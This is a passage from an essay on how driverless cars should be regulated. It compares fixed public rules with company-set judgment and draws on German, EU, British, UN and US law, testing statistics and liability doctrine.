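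Where a proof is impractical, examiners can run set scenarios. Suryana and colleagues describe United Nations guidelines that compare an automated car with a model of a "competent and careful" driver in situations such as another car cutting in or the car ahead braking. The examiner can measure the time left before a collision and check whether the automated car does better than the model. Suryana and colleagues call these cases ethically straightforward because everybody gains when the car avoids a crash. In the van case, however, the passenger gains from an early start while the cyclist bears some of the risk, so somebody would have to decide what a careful driver does there before a model could serve as the benchmark.

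A learned policy usually has no formula that an engineer could compare with a rule, so examiners have to sample its behavior. If it handles $n$ randomly chosen scenes without a failure, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still plausible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad p = \frac{3}{n}$$

A system that completes 25 test runs without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 11 percent. Okamoto and colleagues ran each of their conditions 25 times. They warn that the result for any single condition has an uncertainty interval about 20 percentage points wide, so they based their claims about each model on many conditions combined. Lowering the highest plausible failure rate to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without a failure. In a city where taxis pass 10,000 double-parked vehicles a day, that rate could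 still mean one failure a day.

A simulator can run 30,000 scenes quickly, but the result holds only for streets that resemble the simulated ones. A bigger difficulty is deciding which runs were failures. With a written rule, a program can score the runs, as Chang and colleagues' program did with their rulebook. To assess whether the taxi judged well, people have to rate the runs, and their ratings may depend on whether they read a description or watch a video, and whether they know how the run ended.

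This supports the argument that stated limits make judgment easier to test. A short list of things the taxi must never do is also the kind of target Tolmeijer and colleagues recommend. It remains a matter of opinion whether each decision within those limits was the best one available.

### What rules and people get wrong

Supporters of judgment can fairly reply that rules depend on the same fallible perception as judgment does, as they did when Waymo's cars failed to recognize closed lanes. A proof that a car follows its rule for red lights will not make it stop if it misidentifies a red light as green.

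But rules often need fewer facts, which was Smith's main reason for preferring simple ones. Suppose the taxi gets each fact right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. If comparing braking with swerving takes six facts, the taxi will have all six right only 74 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for a rule that needs one fact. Some rules lose this advantage because they require predictions. To stop for a school bus that is about to unload, for example, a car has to predict what the bus will do.

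The other reply is that nobody has specified or tested human judgment to anything like this level. The driving exam includes no moral dilemmas, and people's answers to them vary with how long they have to decide and whose position they imagine. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) asked Americans whether a car should kill its one passenger or one pedestrian. Of those told to answer within five seconds, 21.5 percent sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5 percent of those given 30 seconds. The share was 32.4 percent among people who imagined themselves as the passenger and 22.8 percent among those who imagined themselves as the pedestrian.

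A machine that changed its answers this much would fail any sensible test of consistency, so it would be unfair to reject machine judgment merely for being imperfect when the alternative is often a tired person with five seconds or less to decide. There is still more reason to test software than human drivers, because every car in a fleet repeats the same mistakes. Software is also far more practical to test. A company can put each new version through 30,000 near-misses before releasing it, which no licensing examiner could do with a learner.

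## Who sets the behavior, and who answers for it?

Someone has to decide what counts as a pass before a company can test new software, and someone has to pay if a release that passed still hurts people. Governments that have acted differ in how much they fix in advance, but most set a few limits and describe the rest in words like "safe" and "careful," which the company has to turn into numbers.

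### Germany's limits

In September 2016, Germany's transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, announced three rules for driverless cars. As The Hastings Center's *Imperfect Solutions to Driverless Car Dilemmas* reports them, a car must put people ahead of property, it must not classify people by features such as size or age, and the manufacturer is liable if something happens.

Dobrindt also created an ethics commission to work out the details, and in June 2017 it published 20 rules. They prohibit any distinction between possible victims by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. Under the rules, programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable, but the people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who have no part in it.

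The commission also held that true dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, cannot be "clearly standardized." Under German criminal law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court that looks at the circumstances afterwards may decide that the driver is not to blame. The commission thought nobody could turn such a judgment into a general instruction beforehand. That is a good reason not to write a list of acceptable victims, but it doesn't answer Gerdes's point that the car will do something in such a situation anyway.

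Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made some of this binding. A driverless car must have a collision-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If every option endangers somebody's life, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics. Geisslinger's risk-distributing planner would probably meet this last requirement because it leaves out age and gender. A planner with extra weights for age groups would violate it. An extra weight for cyclists is harder to classify, because riding a bicycle is not obviously a personal characteristic.

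Under the law, a car that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must put itself into a minimal risk condition, which means stopping in the safest place available with its hazard lights on. It then suggests a maneuver to a technical supervisor, a person who oversees the car remotely, and sends the data needed to assess it. The supervisor can approve the maneuver. If the supervisor orders a different one that would endanger anybody, the car must refuse and stay safely stopped.

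If the ban on crossing the solid line has no exception, the taxi behind the double-parked van has to stop, propose crossing to a human supervisor and wait for an answer. The car follows a fixed rule, and the supervisor exercises the judgment. This works only with enough supervisors, as the late answers to Waymo's cars during the San Francisco blackout showed. The gap in traffic may also close before the supervisor replies, so a useful approval would have to be something like "cross when the lane is clear," which leaves part of the judgment to the car.

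The minister's third rule became less direct. The car's registered keeper is liable for injuries regardless of fault, up to €10 million per accident, and compulsory insurance covers that liability. The insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer, so an injured cyclist doesn't have to prove that the software was defective.

### Permission to break a rule

An expert group that advised the European Commission in 2020 was more open to cars breaking traffic rules on their own. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman et al., 2021) summarizes two of the group's 20 recommendations. Manufacturers should at least ensure that automated vehicles do not increase physical harm to their users or the people around them, compared with a suitable benchmark from conventional driving. The group also recommended considering carefully when a vehicle might be allowed to break a traffic rule.

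To find out whether anyone could write such permissions, Reed and colleagues looked at two simple cases, speeding and driving onto the sidewalk. They drew on a consultation in which Britain's law reform bodies heard from 178 respondents, including carmakers, police forces and charities. Some respondents would never let an automated car speed, arguing that any tolerance would become the real limit. Others would allow it for a few seconds to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrived. Most would let a car mount the sidewalk as a last resort to avoid a collision, and a small majority would let it do so slowly for an emergency vehicle. Only about a third would let a car mount the sidewalk to keep traffic moving.

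Reed and colleagues concluded that no list of exceptions would be enough. They proposed that governments define an *ethical goal function*, a mathematical statement of what the car should aim for and how much each aim counts. It resembles the cost function in a motion planner, except that legislators choose the weights after public consultation. An international body would design the framework and each country would fill in its own values, so a car might load a new function when it crossed a border. Regulators could test the function in simulation first and revise it as evidence came in. Carmakers could still give their cars a sporty or comfortable driving style within the function's limits.

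For the van, a legislature would have to decide how much added risk to a cyclist is acceptable to save a passenger three seconds. Reed and colleagues found deep disagreement even about speeding, so agreement on that seems unlikely. They reply that laws need democratic legitimacy, not unanimous support. That is right, but few voters could tell what changing one weight would do on their street, whereas everybody understands a speed limit that a legislature votes on. The proposal lets the public set the car's values without making the car much easier to predict.

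It also remained a proposal. Reed and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had supplied such a function, and later laws took a different approach.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on May 20, 2024. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if it can travel autonomously, "safely and legally." The Act leaves the meaning of "safely" to a statement of safety principles, which must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for roads to be safer overall.

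The statement is still unfinished. Lightwood told Parliament on June 17 that the government was publishing a draft for comment (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The consultation closed on September 9 (CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out ten draft principles. Cars should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, respond to hazards, behave "in a predictable manner," and take particular care around the people most at risk. They should minimize risk while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk" to any group of road users. The draft doesn't rank these principles, so if obeying a road marking would increase the risk to a pedestrian, the developer has to work out which principle takes priority, much as Montana's drivers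 had to judge how much each listed factor mattered.

The principle about the Highway Code could also turn advice into obligation, because the draft's instruction that cars follow the Code doesn't distinguish its "must" rules from its "should" rules. Tennant and colleagues explain that people must obey the "must" rules, while the "should" rules are advisory, though a court may use a breach of them as evidence.

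The Code already settles much of the van case. It lets a driver cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if this is necessary and the road is clear. A British taxi would therefore have a published exception to follow, but its maker would still have to decide how far away an oncoming car must be for the road to count as clear.

The law reform bodies considered three benchmarks: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and the average driver. The UK government chose the first and proposes to test it mainly through behavior. It regards this as a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted people. Some respondents wanted cars to be better than competent and careful drivers, but the government found no agreed definition of that standard and feared it would delay the benefits of automation.

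It also rejected a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, largely because early fleets will be too small to prove it. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles, and a new fleet is really 20 percent safer. Over $n$ million miles, human drivers would have about $n$ crashes and the fleet about $0.8n$. Chance alone makes such counts vary by roughly $\sqrt{n}$, so the difference starts to stand out when

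$$0.2n > 2\sqrt{n}, \quad \text{or} \quad n > 100$$

A thousand cars driving 100 miles a day each would need almost three years to cover 100 million miles. The minister has to decide whether to authorize the cars before they have driven that far.

The drawback is that "careful and competent" could mean different things to different examiners. The transport technology association ITS UK supported the draft, but its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) called for clear definitions and objective metrics. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark for automated lane keeping, based on a driver good enough to enter the training program for driving examiners.

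Legal responsibility moves from the driver to a company. According to the Scottish Law Commission, the law reform bodies proposed in a consultation before the Act that whoever puts a vehicle forward as self-driving should register as the first point of contact if things go wrong. The Act calls this company the authorized self-driving entity, and regulators can penalize it. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates people injured by a car that was driving itself and can then claim against whoever was at fault.

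### The UN's safety case

Britain's benchmark now has an international counterpart. On June 24, 2026, a UN forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The forum adopted two texts because countries regulate cars in two ways. In Europe, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, while in the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

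One of the two texts is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which each country can build into its own system (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The other, a regulation for countries that approve vehicles, is not yet in force. The official notice of July 30 gives governments six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026), so it could take effect at the end of January 2027. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, 2022).

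The text for approving countries requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver." Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes similar language from the draft of the other text. A car "shall not cause a collision," and if it cannot avoid one, it "shall aim to mitigate its severity." Somebody has to decide what counts as causing a collision, even though these sound like fixed rules. If the taxi pulls out and the speeding oncoming driver hits it, the answer depends on a theory of fault like the one in RSS.

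Companies must present a *safety case* to show that they meet these requirements. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free of unreasonable risk. In the van example, a company might claim that its taxis cross a solid line only when the remaining risk is reasonable. It would support the claim with simulations, track tests and road data, and authorities could audit it or ask for more tests. After launch, the company must monitor its cars, report safety problems and record data that investigators can retrieve.

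According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the texts rely more on this process than on strict pass-or-fail tests of the car. China's delegate said her country's regulation would build on the draft with more detailed provisions.

A safety case lets a company explain a design that no rule-writer thought of, and it makes the company write down its reasoning before anyone gets hurt. But the company chooses the claims and the threshold, and the regulator reviews them. Unless someone also publishes the parts of the safety case that concern cyclists, it doesn't give them a rule to rely on.

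### Federal and state rules in the United States

The United States is unlikely to copy this approach, because federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, such as a numerical limit on stopping distance. "Free from unreasonable risk" probably does not meet that requirement. Sidley thought the US would almost certainly not turn the UN text into domestic regulation, though the text might still influence regulators.

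In January, NHTSA asked for comments on the UN draft, partly to inform possible US action (*Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026). In March, its administrator said it was working toward "minimum performance standards for ADS [automated driving system] competency," as quoted in Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. In June, Just Auto reported that NHTSA was developing safety performance rules for automated vehicles in real operating environments, and in July the agency said it was speeding up this work.

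The changes furthest along are much narrower. They adapt old equipment standards to cars without manual controls, for example by dropping the requirement for a brake pedal, but don't determine how the car should drive.

An objective test could cover known situations well. NHTSA could require a car to stop for a school bus with its stop arm out, at set speeds and in set weather, and any laboratory could check the result. An objective test for improvised police instructions would be harder to write. The law therefore pushes NHTSA toward fixed rules for common cases, and recalls will probably have to handle much of the rest.

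The states have acted faster, mainly on emergencies. *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (Moon, 2026) reported in October that California will penalize robotaxi companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes. The limit is easy to enforce, and it lets companies choose how their cars get out of the way. But a 20-minute delay could kill a patient without triggering a penalty. A separate state law, passed in 2024 and in effect since July 2026, lets police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, for example by making an illegal U-turn.

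Texas's new robotaxi rules regulate the companies more than how the cars drive. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes new requirements for licensing and emergency response plans, along with stronger oversight of fleets. A fire crew can use a response plan to find out whom to call and how to move a stalled car, even if nobody predicted why the car would stall.

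Federal officials want what NHTSA calls "a single national standard." That would let a cyclist expect the same behavior in Austin and San Francisco. It could also stop states from responding quickly to new problems, as California and Texas did here.

### Voters and customers

Most of these laws leave the detailed weights to companies, which have engineers and driving data. But companies also have customers, who usually don't include the cyclist beside the taxi. If leaving more room for cyclists makes trips slower, passengers can switch to a faster competitor. Cyclists can influence the weights only by voting, or by suing after a crash.

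Surveys suggest that this conflict is real. In research that The Hastings Center describes, people approved of cars that would minimize deaths, but most would not buy one that might sacrifice its occupants. One proposal would give each passenger an "ethical knob" with altruistic, impartial and selfish settings. Reed and colleagues oppose it because a passenger's selfish setting could kill a pedestrian who would have survived under another setting. A legislature is better placed to make that choice because it answers to both passengers and pedestrians.

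Respondents to the same survey also rejected government standards for these dilemmas, which is awkward for supporters of public rules. Wendell Wallach adds in the Hastings Center essay that if people refuse to buy safer cars because of how the cars would handle an extremely rare event, more people will die in ordinary crashes. Both points concern dilemmas, however. Voters might feel differently about a rule on passing cyclists, and a taxi passenger has less reason than a car owner to care about it.

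Public authority can also be less democratic than it looks. Tennant and colleagues note that specialists dominate international standard-setting and that debates about road rules for machines use technical language. Regulators and technical experts worked on the UN texts for about ten years, with contributions from industry, and few cyclists could have known about the discussion. A rule that a city council debates in public may therefore have a stronger claim to represent the people on the street, even though it covers only one city.

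### What a victim can point to

A public rule helps people after a crash as well as before it. If the taxi crossed a line that it was illegal to cross, the injured cyclist can show the video to a court. In many US states, breaking a safety law meant to prevent that kind of injury is enough to establish negligence, unless the defendant has an excuse.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A court must presume that a product was defective if it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm the victim suffered, though the company can try to prove otherwise. Where the law requires only reasonable safety, the victim must first establish what was reasonable.

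US courts often approach that by comparing costs. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is negligent for skipping a precaution if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of an accident without it, and $L$ is the resulting loss. Suppose waiting for the cyclist costs the taxi's passenger three seconds, worth 2.5 cents at $30 an hour. If a serious injury is a loss of $5 million, the taxi should wait whenever going first adds a risk of more than one in 200 million.

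A cyclist's lawyer could not estimate such a small probability from one crash. The company could estimate it much better because it has records of millions of passes, so the victim would need that data and an expert to interpret it. The EU directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and lets them ease the burden of proof when a case is technically too complex. That should help, but a lawsuit about a crossed line would still be cheaper.

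Court review also comes late. Suppose the true added risk of serious injury is one in 10 million per pass, 20 times the acceptable level. A fleet that makes 10,000 of these passes a day would seriously injure somebody about once every three years. By then, before any trial had started, the company would have made about 10 million passes under an unreasonable policy.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026, led by a different Reed) argues more generally that supervising autonomous AI after the fact becomes an ineffective way to manage its risks. The paper is mainly about software agents in fields such as finance, and it notes that regulators of self-driving vehicles already tend to rely on testing and certification beforehand. It also points out that liability for machines usually depends on what the responsible people could foresee. A company could say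 that it never foresaw what a learned policy would do, but that excuse would be much weaker if the system had broken a published rule.

Fixed rules create a different problem, because a driverless car records all its violations. Police and prosecutors usually never see minor speeding by human drivers, and they overlook most of it. Reed and colleagues ask whether authorities should charge a company for every recorded breach, however small. Doing so would lead companies to program their cars to obey even pointless rules, which might hold up traffic. But if officials chose which breaches to ignore, they would in effect decide privately which rules apply to machines. A legislature could avoid both problems by writing some leeway into the rule, as Montana did for overtaking.

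A public rule can also protect a company that deserves blame. If a regulator approved crossing when the oncoming car is 150 meters away, and that proves too close, the company will say that it followed the rule. US federal law limits this defense for vehicle standards, since meeting them does not exempt a manufacturer from ordinary liability. That keeps some pressure on companies to do better than the rule requires, but it also gives those that obey the rule less certainty about their liability.

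### The same mistake in every car

Software repeats the behavior set for it, no matter who sets it. Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025), in *‘That’s just weird’*, interviewed 46 experts about driverless cars that must choose whom to kill. Thirty-three had direct experience developing driverless cars, and three worked on regulating them. Sixteen of the 46 said that such decisions come from outside the car, mostly from its designers.

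The experts disagreed about whether uniform decisions are desirable. One said that with a single algorithm, "every AV will do one thing," whereas human drivers would each decide differently, and thought that variety was good. Another liked the idea of having to write society's principles into code, because it would remove the inconsistencies of human reasoning. Several would trust the machine more than a human driver if they could follow the reasons for its decisions.

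Milford and colleagues interviewed people about fatal dilemmas, and such interviews can't show how common a view is. In ordinary traffic, variety among drivers has a drawback, since a cyclist can't tell which kind of driver is coming. Its main benefit is that it limits the damage from any one mistake.

Suppose 1,000 cars in a city meet a new kind of road marking, and whoever decides how to treat it has a 5 percent chance of getting it wrong.

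| Who decides | Cars in error, on average | Chance that no car errs | Chance that every car errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 drivers, each separately | 50 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| Four companies with 250 cars each | 50 | 81% | About 1 in 160,000 |
| One public rule for all | 50 | 95% | 5% |

The average number of mistakes is the same in every row. When drivers decide separately, about 50 get it wrong each time, with little effect on the city. One public rule usually produces no mistakes, but one time in 20 all 1,000 cars get it wrong at once. Emergency services can cope more easily with a few badly placed cars every day than with 1,000 on the same afternoon.

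The risk of a mistake counts against fixed public rules more than against company judgment, because a mistake in a public rule affects every company's fleet. Letting companies set their own policies also allows a regulator to compare them. If one company's taxis wait for cyclists and another's do not, injury records may eventually show which policy is better.

Outsiders can read public rules before they take effect, which should make mistakes like Waymo's school bus error rarer. If scrutiny reduced the chance of error from 5 percent to 2, the average number of affected cars would fall from 50 to 20. A shared rule also makes different companies' cars compatible, as TCAS does for aircraft by giving them paired instructions.

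A mistake in a public rule takes longer to correct than one in a company's software. Waymo installed its school bus fix within two weeks, while governments get six months just to object to a change in the UN regulation. A legislature that writes detailed rules for machines should probably give an agency the power to suspend a rule quickly.

### Public targets, flexible methods

Supporters of judgment can accept public authority over results and still want companies to choose the methods. A government would state how safe cars must be and for whom, and engineers would find the best way to meet that requirement. The British and UN standards largely follow this model. It also avoids writing today's technology into law. A following distance based on human reaction time would waste road space on a car that reacts in half a second, and a rule for today's sensors might be wrong in five years.

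A target has to cover how risk is distributed as well as the total. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 80 vehicle occupants and 20 cyclists in a year, and a fleet doing the same driving would injure 40 occupants and 30 cyclists. Total injuries would fall by 30 percent, but cyclist injuries would rise by 50 percent. The fleet would do well against a target for total injuries, but the draft British principle against a disproportionate increase in risk to any group would rule it out.

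Even a fair target does very little to help a cyclist predict the next ten seconds. Two fleets could injure equally few cyclists, one by always waiting for them and the other by judging gaps extremely well. The cyclist can relax only around the first, and only after learning which company's taxi it is. The draft British principles call for predictable behavior but let each company decide what that behavior will be.

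A regulator could close part of this gap without choosing the method. It could require each company to publish a few commitments, along the lines of Tsipursky's safety contract, and penalize any breach. Companies could make different commitments and change them after giving notice. The injured cyclist could then cite a commitment in court, even where the legislature had written no rule. But in a city with four companies, a cyclist might have to remember four sets of commitments. That is a good reason for the city or the state to choose one set for the most common situations, where people have a second or two to react.
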